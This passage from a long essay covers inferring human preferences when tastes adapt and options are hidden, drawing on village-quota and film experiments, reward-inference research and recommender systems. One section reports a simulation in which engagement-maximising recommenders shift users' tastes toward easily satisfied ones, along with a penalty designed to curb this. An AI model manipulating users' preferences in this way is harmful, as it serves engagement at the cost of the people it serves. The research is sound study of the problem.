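George Stigler and Gary Becker took a different approach in their 1977 paper *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. As von Weizsäcker summarises it, they assumed that everyone has the same fixed preferences and rejected explanations of behaviour that appeal to differences in taste. On this view, saying that someone eats chocolate ice cream because he prefers chocolate adds nothing to the fact that he chooses it.

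They explained acquired tastes as acquired skills. In their account, someone who has listened to a lot of music gets more out of an hour of it, so she listens more, although what she ultimately wants hasn't changed. The labourer who has settled in the city likewise knows where to eat and whom to ask for work, and he would have to start again if he left. If only his skills have changed, and not what he ultimately wants, we can judge both places by one ranking, and the problem of the two residents disappears.

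Assuming that tastes are fixed is useful because it makes an observer look for a constraint or a missing skill before deciding that a person wants less. Haegele's frightened employees are a good example of what he might find. But someone determined to keep tastes fixed can always suppose another skill that nobody has measured. The American lawyers who lost interest in partnership are very unlikely to have become less skilled at being partners.

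In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (2021), Bernheim and colleagues model people who can choose their tastes to some extent. Each person adopts a worldview, which shapes how they judge their experiences. People differ in "mindset flexibility", the weight they give to the worldview they expect to hold later relative to the one they hold now.

A simplified version with the labourer's numbers shows what flexibility does. Judged by his present outlook, the city scores 9, and judged by the outlook he expects to have there, it scores 12. If he gives the later outlook a weight of λ, the city scores

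9(1 − λ) + 12λ = 9 + 3λ

Staying in the countryside scores 10, so he will move straight to the city if λ is more than a third. Two labourers with identical tastes today could therefore make opposite choices, and an observer would probably conclude that one of them liked the city more.

All three theories can explain why a man from the country ends up happy in the city. His tastes may have followed his circumstances, he may have learned how to live there, or he may have adopted a new outlook. To find out how much circumstances matter, researchers have to change them for some people and not for others.

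### Girls in villages with women leaders

India reserves some leadership positions on its village councils for women, and it has assigned these quotas to villages at random. Villages with and without a quota should therefore have been alike on average beforehand. *Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls* (Beaman, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) used 8,453 surveys of adolescents aged 11 to 15 and their parents, from 495 villages, to compare people's hopes for boys and for girls.

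The gap in favour of boys was 25% smaller among parents and 32% smaller among adolescents in villages where the quota had required a woman leader for two election cycles than in villages that had never had a quota.

Girls' schooling and housework also changed. According to J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised evaluations, boys in villages without a quota were 6% more likely than girls to attend school and 4% more likely to be able to read and write. Girls did 79 minutes more housework a day than boys. By the second cycle of female leadership, the gap in education had closed and the gap in housework had narrowed by 18 minutes.

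Beaman and colleagues found no evidence that young women's job opportunities had changed, and concluded that the leaders had mainly acted as role models. That is a reasonable reading, but leaders could affect more than jobs. A council that put in a nearer well, for example, would give girls more time for school. Parents largely decide whether a girl can stay in school, so her options improve when their hopes for her rise. Some of the girls may also have wanted an education all along and said so only once it seemed worthwhile.

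Some evidence suggests that the effects went beyond what people told interviewers. *Powerful women and aspirations in India*, a related study of the quotas by Beaman, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, found that women were more likely to stand for council seats, and to win them, where the law had required a woman chief at the previous two elections.

Television may have had a similar influence. The review *Policies and interventions to remove gender-related barriers to girls' school participation* describes a study by Jensen and Oster, who followed women in five Indian states from 2001 to 2003 as cable television reached their villages. After cable arrived, attitudes to women became more equal and fewer girls dropped out of school, with no such change for boys. But nobody assigned cable at random, so the villages that got it early may have been changing anyway. Jensen and Oster wanted more research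 on whether seeing life elsewhere was the cause.

### Four short films in Ethiopia

A woman leader can influence villagers through her decisions in office as well as by her example, while a film can only show them an example. Bernard, Dercon and colleagues (2026), in *The Future in Mind*, tested the effect of films in Doba, a poor and mountainous district of Ethiopia. They surveyed 1,152 households in 64 villages in late 2010. They randomly chose some of these households and invited the head and his or her spouse to watch four 15-minute documentaries about people from similar places who had got out of poverty by their own efforts. One of these people, Teyiba, started a flour-trading business by carrying the loads on her back. A placebo group watched an Ethiopian entertainment programme, and a control group only answered the surveys.

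The team had reported early results in a 2014 working paper, based on a visit six months after the screenings. They went back after five years and found 96% of the households. Compared with the control group, people who saw the documentaries were working about an extra hour a day on their farms, had 20% more tools and were spending about 36% more on their children's education. Twice as many of the children who were of school age at the screening had finished primary school. Households reported a week and a half less food insecurity in the previous year, but their spending on consumption hadn't changed. The entertainment programme had no effect, so the results weren't due to the novelty of an outing or a visit from researchers.

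These effects are very large for an hour of film. Bernard and colleagues are cautious about how far the effects would carry over to other places, because no household in the sample owned a television at the start and the screening was a memorable event. Similar programmes elsewhere have had mixed results.

The researchers asked people what income and wealth they would like to achieve, and what level of education they would like for their oldest child. Five years later, people who had seen the documentaries gave higher answers than either of the other groups. These answers don't quite measure preferences, since a farmer who used to aspire to $4,000 a year and now aspires to $6,000 surely preferred $6,000 all along. Bernard and colleagues regard the answers as close to the upper limit of what people think is possible. In 2014 they suggested that poor people may overlook some of the investments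 they could make when they picture their future. On that account, the films added options to people's choice sets but left the way they ranked options much the same.

The films don't seem to have worked by teaching people about farming, because beliefs about the returns to technology didn't change. Patience and attitudes to risk didn't change either. Viewers became more inclined to think they controlled their own lives, but that effect had disappeared by the fifth year.

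The higher aspirations could also be partly a result of the households' success. Before the films, the third of households with the most durable goods already aspired to about one and a half times as much income as the poorest third. If people aspire to more as they own more, five years of extra work would have raised aspirations whether or not the films did so directly. The evidence that aspirations rose first comes from surveys done straight after the screening and six months later, when the effects were positive but noisier. Bernard and colleagues think aspirations and success probably reinforced each other.

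Elster's soldiers were more frustrated where promotion was more likely, which suggests that people who learn to hope for more may become dissatisfied with what they have. That didn't happen in Doba, where well-being rose slightly.

### Better wants, or just different ones?

The experiments in India and Ethiopia are good evidence that people's hopes depend on what they see others like them doing, but the experiments can't show whether the new hopes are better than the old ones. As with the labourer's two homes, a father may be content with his plans for his daughter whether or not his village has a quota.

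Parents in the quota villages have one advantage in that they can remember life under male leaders, while many of their children can't. An eleven-year-old whose village has had a woman leader for two election cycles has grown up with that arrangement, and her ambitions may have adapted to it as much as another girl's have adapted to its absence.

Von Weizsäcker's ranking doesn't straightforwardly favour the quota villages either. Their residents didn't come to have women leaders through a series of steps they preferred, since the law required them to elect a woman. If they kept electing women afterwards, that would show they approved of the change once they had got used to it, but his theory predicts such approval for almost any change people live with for long enough.

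The stronger case for the quota villages rests on facts that don't depend on anyone's tastes. More of the girls there can read, and they have more time to themselves. A girl who can read is still free to become a housewife, but she also has alternatives that are mostly closed to a girl who can't. Households in Doba went hungry less often, which was presumably good for them whatever tastes they had acquired.

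An AI that learned what parents want from villages without a quota would infer that they care less about schooling for girls than for boys. That would predict parents' choices in those villages fairly accurately next year. But if the AI used it to allocate scholarships, fewer would go to girls, and fewer girls would grow up to be women whose example might have changed the parents' minds. Averaging in data from the quota villages would reduce this mistake but not remove it. The AI would do better to analyze the two groups of villages separately and record who had been leading each village.

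## A shopper and a robot: inferring wants when options are hidden or missing

An AI that learned from the Indian villages could look up which of them had a woman leader. Finding out what options a particular person had is often much harder. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper in a supermarket that sells two packs of peanuts. One is expensive and has flashy packaging, while the other is cheaper, plainer and contains more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack, so she buys it. A robot that watches her and assumes she considered both packs will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and getting fewer peanuts.

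The robot is wrong about her choice set, so the Boltzmann formula can lead it to the wrong conclusion even if the rest of its model is right. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods that infer preferences from people's journeys, warns that a learned reward can reflect constraints and beliefs that the model leaves out. Someone who never cycles to work because the only route is a motorway may seem to dislike cycling.

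This problem only partly applies to language models. When a rater compares two answers, the menu is those two answers. But developers also train models to imitate human-written answers, and nobody knows what else the writers could have written. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, point out that the standard model of such choices assumes complete information about the menu.

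### Five ways to get the menu wrong

Freedman and colleagues compare the person's real options with the ones the robot assumes. The robot may leave out options she had, add options she didn't have, or both. The researchers also ask whether, of all the options on both lists, the one that best fits what she really wants was open to her. These two comparisons give five classes of error, which they tested in simulations.

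| Class | The robot's list of her options | Was the best option open to her? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves some out | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds some | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Leaves some out and adds others | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds some | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Leaves some out and adds others | No | 2.059 |

There is no B1, because a list that only omits options can't include one the person lacked. The peanut shopper belongs in B2 if she would have preferred the cheaper pack. The researchers exclude cases in which the person does something the robot's list left out, since that would reveal the error and the robot could fall back on a safe default.

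The simulations used four grids of 20 by 20 squares, some of them containing lava. A simulated person chose the best route she could from the top left corner, given how much she minded lava and how many points she lost with each step. Reaching the goal in the bottom right corner was worth 2 points. The robot saw her route, worked out what she probably wanted, and planned its own route. Regret is how many points worse that route was, by her true standards, than the route the robot would have planned if it had known her real options. Regret is negative when the robot's mistake about her options led it to plan a better route.

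The median regret was zero in every class, so the robot's mistake often made no difference to how well it did. The high average for B3 comes from a few large losses, the worst of which was 24.7 points. That average is imprecise because each class has only 24 cases, but the worst losses in A3 and B2 were less than 2 points.

The researchers also measured entropy, which is higher when the robot spreads its belief more evenly over the possible rewards. Robots that left out some of the person's options (A1) tended to become too confident, and robots that added options (A2) tended not to be confident enough. This can't be a general rule, because a robot that assumes a person had only one option learns nothing from her taking it and ends up less confident than it should be.

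These experiments drew the lists of routes at random, but people don't overlook options at random. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to hear "goal" as the place where one ought to finish. The robot's list also included a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The person gave the robot a long route through some lava, and the robot assumed that she had considered the safer route and rejected it. The regret was 0.666, about a third of the value of the goal.

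### Why some mistakes cancel out

The average regrets for A1 and A2 are equal and opposite because the two classes are mirror images. Suppose a person has menu X in one case and the robot assumes menu Y, while in another case she has Y and the robot assumes X. If she would choose the same route from both menus, the robot sees the same evidence in both cases. Its loss from using Y instead of X in the first case therefore equals its gain from using X instead of Y in the second. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is exactly zero when mirror-image cases are equally likely and the person's choice is the same from either menu.

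The two mistakes are probably not equally common outside a simulation. Someone who has always had a choice of jobs seems more likely to assume a poor woman has options she lacks than to overlook ones she has.

### How a robot can learn the opposite of the truth

In one of the B3 examples, the person had two poor routes and chose the one with slightly less lava. On the robot's list, that route was the longest and had the most lava, so the robot inferred that she wanted to spend as long as possible walking through lava.

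Suppose, for example, that a woman can earn 2 a day making lace or 1 a day breaking stones, and she makes lace. A learner with β set to 1 initially assigns equal probability to her liking money (each unit of pay is worth +1 to her) and disliking it (each unit is worth −1).

| Jobs the learner thinks she could have had | Odds after she chooses lace |
|---|---|
| Stones (1), lace (2) | 2.7 to 1 that she likes money |
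| Stones (1), lace (2), shop (3), office (4) | 2.7 to 1 that she dislikes money |
| Lace (2), shop (3), office (4) | 7.4 to 1 that she dislikes money |

The first row is her real situation. In the second, which is a B2 error, she seems to have turned down two better-paid jobs, but she has also turned down a worse-paid one. In the last row, which is a B3 error, the learner's list of options leaves out the stone-breaking, so she seems to have picked the worst-paid job available.

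Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err on the side of assuming a large menu, because this makes A2 errors more likely and B3 errors less likely. That is reasonable advice for a robot that has overlooked the stone-breaking, but the learner went wrong by adding the shop and the office. A robot that assumes a very large menu will also rarely see a person do something it thought impossible, so it loses its best warning that the menu is wrong.

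### Three choices of home-based work

Now consider a woman who takes home-based work on three separate occasions. A learner starts with even odds that she prefers home-based work or work outside the home. Whichever she prefers is better for her by Δr, and βΔr = 2. If both kinds of work are available, the formula gives

P(home-based work, if she prefers it) = e² / (e² + 1) ≈ 0.88

P(home-based work, if she prefers outside work) = 1 / (e² + 1) ≈ 0.12

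Each time she takes home-based work, the odds that she prefers it go up by a factor of e², or about 7.4. After three times, they have risen from even to e⁶, or about 403 to 1. But if there was no outside work and she had to earn something, she would have taken home-based work whichever she preferred. A learner that knows this should still have even odds, however many times she makes that choice.

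A learner that wrongly assumes she could have worked outside the home becomes nearly certain that she prefers to work at home. If she does prefer it, this is an A2 error, and the learner's belief is closer to the truth than that of a learner that knew about the local job market. If she would rather work outside the home, it is a B2 error and the belief is false. Her three choices can't show which error the learner has made.

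It would be better for the learner to treat the menu as uncertain. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that outside work was available throughout, the odds after three choices are

(0.5 × 0.88³ + 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.12³ + 0.5) ≈ 1.7

After twenty choices of home-based work in a row, the odds fall to about 1.1 to 1. By then, the learner calculates a 96% probability that there was no outside work, because the formula implies that even a woman who preferred working at home would probably have tried something else at least once. That inference depends on the formula's assumption that people occasionally pick the worse option, since a woman set on working at home would have chosen it all twenty times even if outside work was available.

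### An offer of outside work

Suppose someone now offers the woman a job outside the home.

| What is true of her | Without the offer | With the offer |
|---|---|---|
| She has wanted outside work all along | Works at home | Takes the job |
| She came to prefer home-based work because there was nothing else | Works at home | Works at home |
| She would have preferred home-based work anyway | Works at home | Works at home |

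If she takes the job, a learner that had even odds should move to 7.4 to 1 in favour of outside work. The learner that was at 403 to 1 in favour of home-based work would still be at 55 to 1. She would have to choose outside work three times to bring that learner back to even odds.

If she declines, she may have adapted to prefer home-based work, or she may always have preferred it. Both explanations predict the same behaviour now, so her refusal doesn't change the learner's odds between them. She may also still have a blocked preference, since the offer removes only one obstacle. She might badly want the job but turn it down because her husband objects or because she has nobody to look after her children.

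Her history could help distinguish an adapted taste from an original one. If she looked for outside work for years and lost interest after the local factory closed, her taste probably adapted. But many women in her position would have no such history, because there never was a factory. Some transport researchers use a person's past choices, or those of similar people, to decide which options to put on that person's menu. *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026) develops this method. It would correctly omit outside work if she never had access to it, but it could also omit a job that she could have taken every year and never wanted.

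She could try the outside job for a few months and then choose again. The early weeks might be misleading, because she would still be learning what the job is like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer preferences from someone who is still learning what is best for her. It finds that an observer can't generally recover her full ranking just from knowing that her choices improve over time, since she may never show how she ranks the options she gives up on. A long trial has a different problem, because she may acquire a new taste, as von Weizsäcker's labourer does in the town.

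We could also ask her. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) built a robot that asks about whatever a person's teaching left unclear and tells the person which aspects of the task each question is about. When questions were few, this targeting did up to 30.8% better than the standard method in simulation, and both the targeting and the explanations helped in a study with real users. A useful question for the home worker would change only one obstacle, for example by asking whether she would take the outside job if it came with childcare. Her answer may be a poor forecast of what she would do, but *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) shows that even biased answers to hypothetical questions can improve estimates from choices, provided the answers depend on the same hidden traits as the choices. A woman's answers may not meet that condition if she says what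 her husband wants to hear.

The remaining evidence comes from women who never faced the constraint. Suppose that 40% of women prefer to work at home in towns with plenty of outside jobs, and that 70% turn down outside jobs in towns that have just got their first ones. If the women are otherwise alike and face the same obstacles, and the lack of jobs led none of them to prefer outside work, then 30 of every 70 women who decline do so because of that earlier lack, though we can't tell from the comparison which 30.

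The women may not be alike, since those who wanted outside work may have moved to the towns that had it. Wang (2026) shows in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* that if people's menus depend on their tastes, any pattern of choices could come from perfectly rational people. Menus also depend on tastes when software selects what each person sees. Wang's main remedy is to compare several places where tastes differ but the same rule determines who gets which menu. Random assignment, as with the village quotas in India, avoids the problem.

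### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even if a person always acts in the best way for herself, many reward functions will fit what she does. For example, a reward of zero for everything always fits, because every action is then as good as any other. Ng and Russell called this problem "degeneracy" in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They proposed choosing the reward function under which her behaviour is better than the alternatives by the widest margin, but that function may not be the right one.

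Later work describes the ambiguity exactly for people who follow the Boltzmann formula and plan ahead. Write r(s, a) for the reward of taking action a in situation s, s′ for the situation that the action leads to, and γ for the discount factor, which says how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. For any function h that assigns a number to each situation, the reward

r(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

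predicts the same behaviour as r. (If the outcome is uncertain, h(s′) is an average.) *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the proof that, for a known environment and discount factor, there are no other rewards that do so.

The extra terms add points at one step and subtract them at a later one. Suppose a woman takes a bus to an office, and h is 5 at the office and 0 at home. The altered reward adds nearly 5 points when she sets out and subtracts 5 when she leaves the office, so it doesn't change what she should do. But if the bus stops running, a learner that uses the altered reward will predict that she keeps setting out every morning, because she still gets the points for setting out and never reaches the office, so she never loses them by leaving it.

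*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and computer scientists deal with this ambiguity. A common solution is to assume that the reward of one action in each situation is known, such as zero for doing nothing. But doing nothing is probably not worth zero to a home worker whose family would then go hungry. If the assumption is wrong, the model still fits the observed behaviour perfectly, but its predictions may be wrong when circumstances change.

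Another solution is to observe the same person in two environments. If her actions have sufficiently different effects in each, we can infer her rewards from her behaviour, up to a constant. This supports the idea of offering the home worker a different job. However, the proof requires her rewards to be the same in both environments, so it doesn't apply if her preferences adapt to the new job.

The methods can still work well on narrower problems. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps learned from 110 million trips how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of its routes by 16–24%. Inferring preferences is easier in this case because people who ask for directions nearly always want to reach their destination.

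### Why the simplest explanation isn't enough

People also make mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function, which contains everything she wants, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour. The paper's first theorem is that, for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof is trivial, since the planner can produce that behaviour whatever the reward is.

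The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any combination of planner and reward that explains the behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so no combination can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But a programmer who has the behaviour needs very little extra code to produce any of these explanations:

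- She wants nothing at all and would act this way regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and always succeeds.
- She wants to do anything but what she does, and always fails.

Preferring simplicity therefore doesn't rule out explanations that nobody would accept. Starting from a sensible explanation doesn't help either, because reversing both her wants and her planning gives another explanation of about the same length. These results hold for any programming language in which a few basic operations are short to write. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a person is much more complicated than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify how strong each of her biases is.

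The observer in these proofs already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching her for longer wouldn't help. He needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. When the home worker takes the outside job, we infer that she wanted it by assuming that people don't reliably take jobs they would rather not have. To believe her explanation, we must also assume that people usually mean what they say. These are good assumptions, and people routinely rely on something like them when they agree about what somebody else wants, but a learner can't get them from behaviour alone.

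*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training a system to infer wants from behaviour, using tasks where we already know what people want. It mentions earlier researchers who estimated drivers' skill by assuming that nobody wants to hit an obstacle. It would be much harder to find examples of home-based work where everyone agrees on what the worker wants.

### Learning constraints and wants together

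Many researchers have tried to infer people's constraints as well as their preferences. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) simulated walkers on a small grid. Half of the walkers liked grass, half liked rocks, and none could cross water. The learner saw 20 of their routes, without labels showing who had taken which.

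The learner first sorts the routes into groups and estimates the preferences behind each group. It then tries marking unvisited squares as forbidden. Marking a square removes every route that crosses it from the available options, which makes the routes people took more probable. The learner keeps the mark if it improves the fit by more than a set threshold. Walkers with different tastes should help, because a square that everyone avoids is more likely to be forbidden than one that only the grass-lovers avoid.

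The method recovered both sets of tastes fairly well. Its error in finding constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods. Separating the two tastes seems to explain little of this improvement, since in one test the full method had an error of 0.0233 and a version that treated all the walkers as having the same taste had an error of 0.0267.

The method also marked some ordinary squares as forbidden because no walker had happened to visit them. With a low threshold, it can do the same to squares that the walkers merely disliked. In a town where no woman has an outside job, it could make either mistake about outside work. If even one woman had such a job, the method would treat the others as free to do the same, because it detects only absolute prohibitions that apply to everyone. It would have missed the pressure from managers at the German manufacturer, who frightened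 many of their staff out of applying but didn't stop everyone.

Other work makes the problem easier by assuming that the learner already knows what people want. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, infer safe behaviour when the rewards are visible but the constraints are not. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, study a robot that watches two others carry an object to a known destination. One of the two has a hidden fault, such as a joint that can't turn fully, but its movements may not reveal the fault because its partner compensates. The observer therefore infers which fault would best explain how the two move together. In simulations, it then worked with the faulty robot almost as well as if it had known the fault from the start.

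The same idea might help with people. If a home worker's brother always takes her lace to market, she may not be free to go herself. But to infer this, the observer would need to know that she wanted to go, whereas Ye and colleagues' robot knows where the object is supposed to end up.

Economists have worked on hidden menus since the 1970s. According to *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026), they have typically separated preferences from the options people consider by restricting one or the other, or by requiring particular kinds of variation in the data. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) assumes little more than a minimum size for each person's menu. Such weak assumptions generally lead to a range of possible preferences instead of a single estimate.

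Aguiar and Kashaev (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, show how to recover both menus and preferences from at least three choices per person. Someone who keeps switching between the same two breakfast cereals is probably considering only those two. When they applied the method to American households' cereal purchases, they found that ignoring differences in menus biased estimates of how shoppers respond to prices.

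Their method assumes that each person's menu stays the same and that she has some chance of choosing everything on it. Those assumptions are plausible for cereal, but they make the method treat an option she would never choose as one she doesn't have. A woman who has come to reject outside work completely would look the same as one who has none available. Asking local employers whether they hire women would be an easier way to tell the two apart.

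## Recommender systems: learning tastes from a menu the system chose

Anyone watching the home worker had to guess which jobs she could have taken. A recommender system, software that decides which posts, videos or products each person sees, has a record of everything it has shown a user, so it mostly avoids the supermarket robot's mistake. It can still be wrong about the user's tastes, because it learns them from clicks on a menu it chose and then uses what it has learned to choose the next one.

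Some selection is unavoidable because users of X write about 400 million posts a day and each read only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. Brown (2026) describes in *Recommended Selves* how a typical platform removes posts that break its rules, picks out about 500 that might interest the user, and ranks those mainly by predicted engagement, which covers anything from sharing a post to lingering over it. One simplified formula multiplies the chance of a like by 1, a comment by 3 and a share by 10, then adds the results. A post with a 20% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a share would get 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 points from those two terms.

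### Three months of cookery videos

Suppose a woman likes cookery and history videos equally, and clicks on half of the videos she sees of each kind. (The numbers are invented.) In the first week the system shows her ten of each, and by chance she clicks on six cookery videos and four history videos. A gap of two or more clicks would occur about half the time. From then on, the system fills all 20 places with whichever kind has the higher estimated click rate.

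| Week | Cookery videos clicked | History videos clicked | Estimated rate for cookery | Estimated rate for history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 10 of 20 | None shown | 53% | 40% |
| 3 | 10 of 20 | None shown | 52% | 40% |

The estimate for cookery soon gets close to the truth, but the estimate for history stays wrong because the woman can't click on videos that the system doesn't show her. So far nothing about her has changed. The system is only missing data, and an engineer could fix that by reserving a few recommendations each week for history.

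Now suppose that after three months she has picked up some techniques and grown fond of the presenters. She clicks on 70% of cookery videos, but her interest in history has faded and she would click on only 40% of history videos. Her new taste is an adaptive preference, and it makes the system's once-mistaken estimate for history correct. An engineer who showed her ten history videos now would see about four clicks and might conclude that the system had been right about her from the start. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2025) uses the term "performativity" for predictions that influence what they predict, and this one would be self-fulfilling.

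She could also click on 70% of cookery videos without liking them any more than before. She may have acquired a habit she doesn't endorse, such as opening the app at breakfast and watching whatever comes up first.

| What has happened | If history videos come back | If someone asks what she wants to see |
|---|---|---|
| The system is missing data | She clicks on half of them | Equal amounts of both |
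| Her taste has changed | She clicks on 40% | Mostly cookery |
| She has a habit she doesn't endorse | She clicks on 40% | Less cookery, or less of everything |

The engineer can't use her clicks to tell the last two cases apart. To find out whether the feed caused either of them, the engineer would also need to compare her with similar people who had a different feed.

The usual tests of a recommender would count a rise in a user's click rate from 50% to 70% as an improvement. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes the dominant approach as treating users' behaviour as the truth about their satisfaction.

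Poor data can narrow people's menus even without a feedback loop. Suppose that 80 people in 100 prefer cookery and 20 prefer history, and that the system reads each person's taste correctly 75% of the time. It will classify 35 people as preferring history, but 20 of them will actually prefer cookery. A system that shows each person what they are most likely to prefer will therefore show cookery to everyone. Haupt (2025), in *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, shows more generally that when errors are equally likely in both directions, recommendations become more concentrated and users' welfare more unequal than with full information.

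### Simulated users whose tastes can move

The system in the example changed the woman's taste by accident. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) raises a concern about systems trained to maximise engagement over a long period. Such a system can raise its score by moving users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy.

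They proposed that designers estimate these shifts before releasing a recommender. The designers would train a model on records of what people saw and chose, then use it to predict how the same people's tastes would develop under a different system. The model has to assume a rule that connects tastes to choices, and the researchers used a version of the Boltzmann formula.

Nobody can observe real people's tastes directly to check such predictions, so the researchers simulated users. Each user's taste was a direction, like a compass bearing, and she got more out of items that pointed the same way. All the users started near 130°. Their choices were most predictable around 80° and 270°, which made users with those tastes more profitable for the recommender. Users partly adopted whatever tastes would suit the items they expected to see, roughly as in Bernheim and colleagues' theory of chosen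 preferences.

Carroll and colleagues looked for changes in taste that they could trust not to be too harmful, which they called "safe shifts", and treated anything far from these as suspicious. This didn't require them to define good tastes. In one safe shift, a user's tastes stayed as they were at the start. In another, they developed as they would with a recommender that picked items at random. The researchers then valued the items users chose by the users' tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have had with the random recommender. They trained the "penalised" systems to do well on all three measures.

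| Recommender | Value by tastes at the time | Value by initial tastes | Value by tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Immediate, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The system that maximised long-term engagement achieved the highest engagement, but the items users ended up choosing had roughly zero value when judged by their initial tastes. It had pushed nearly everyone's tastes into the same small region. The system that optimised only one step ahead also did this, though less strongly, so shortening a recommender's time horizon reduces the problem without removing it.

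The penalty reduced the long-term system's engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but a company that sells advertising would probably disagree. The improvements in the other two columns are less impressive than they look, because the penalised systems were trained on those measures.

The method still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one when the researchers replaced the simulated users' true rules with a model learned from the users' past choices. But the learned model overestimated the unpenalised system, giving it a total of 7.17 across the three measures when the true total was 3.36.

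These results come from a simulation that the researchers designed so that a long-term system would gain by shifting tastes. They show that the problem is possible and that a penalty can reduce it, but not how often real recommenders cause it. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured this.

Their baselines are also debatable. The method would penalize a recommender for raising the hopes of parents in Doba by showing them the Ethiopian documentaries. Carroll and colleagues accept that it will flag some harmless changes, and say they don't want a system that tries to keep tastes fixed. The random feed allows some change, but it is still a menu, and would mostly contain whatever people upload most.

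Since then, researchers have formally compared possible objectives for such systems and measured the effects of real feeds. Carroll and Dragan helped with one of those measurements, though it didn't test the penalty.

### What people click on and what they say they want

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that the site's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets together and asked about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

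Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that the ranking had picked, by 0.06 standard deviations. Among political tweets, though, they rated the ranking's picks 0.18 standard deviations lower, and those picks were also much angrier. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based ranking.

This looks like a habit that people don't endorse. But the audit covered only one moment for each user, so it could show a gap between what people did and what they said, but not whether Twitter had created it. Some users may have been unable to resist a political argument long before they joined.

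Ranking by people's answers would have its own drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's tweets by those answers, the feed became less angry and less hostile, mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. It still contained about as much hostility towards that side as before. People were also choosing from only about 20 tweets, half of which the engagement ranking had selected, so even their stated wants came from a menu the system had partly chosen.

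Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, looked for a loop of this kind on X. They compared the values that 715 American users said they held with the values expressed in their feeds in autumn 2024. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values (average correlation 0.30), but the posts the algorithm promoted from among these tended not to (correlation −0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a replication it disappeared for Republicans.

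People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted less well. X can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so someone who replies to object to a post may be shown more posts they object to. This loop is plausible, but Epstein and colleagues say it still needs a causal test. They also had few replies to study, since replies made up only 6.8% of the engagements they recorded, which would be about 65 of the 961 they analysed.

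### Switching the algorithm off, and on

Other researchers have run randomized experiments to test whether changing people's feeds changes their views. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of a ranked one. Milli and colleagues report that this had no significant effect on how people felt about the two parties over a period of up to three months. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes a related experiment in which 23,377 users saw about a third less content from sources that shared their politics. The researchers found no measurable effect on eight outcomes, including how extreme people's views were and whether they believed false claims. The estimates were precise enough to make a large effect during the campaign unlikely.

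Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, made recommendations more one-sided instead. They built a copy of YouTube and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 people in total. In three of these, people chose up to five videos in a row. At each step, some people saw four recommendations of which three took the same side as the last video, while others saw an even split. The one-sided version affected what people watched and for how long, but it barely changed their attitudes to gun control or the minimum wage. This is good evidence that such recommendations don't quickly convert large numbers of people, but each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, so it is little evidence about the effects of years of use. Liu and colleagues also don't rule out effects on a small, vulnerable group.

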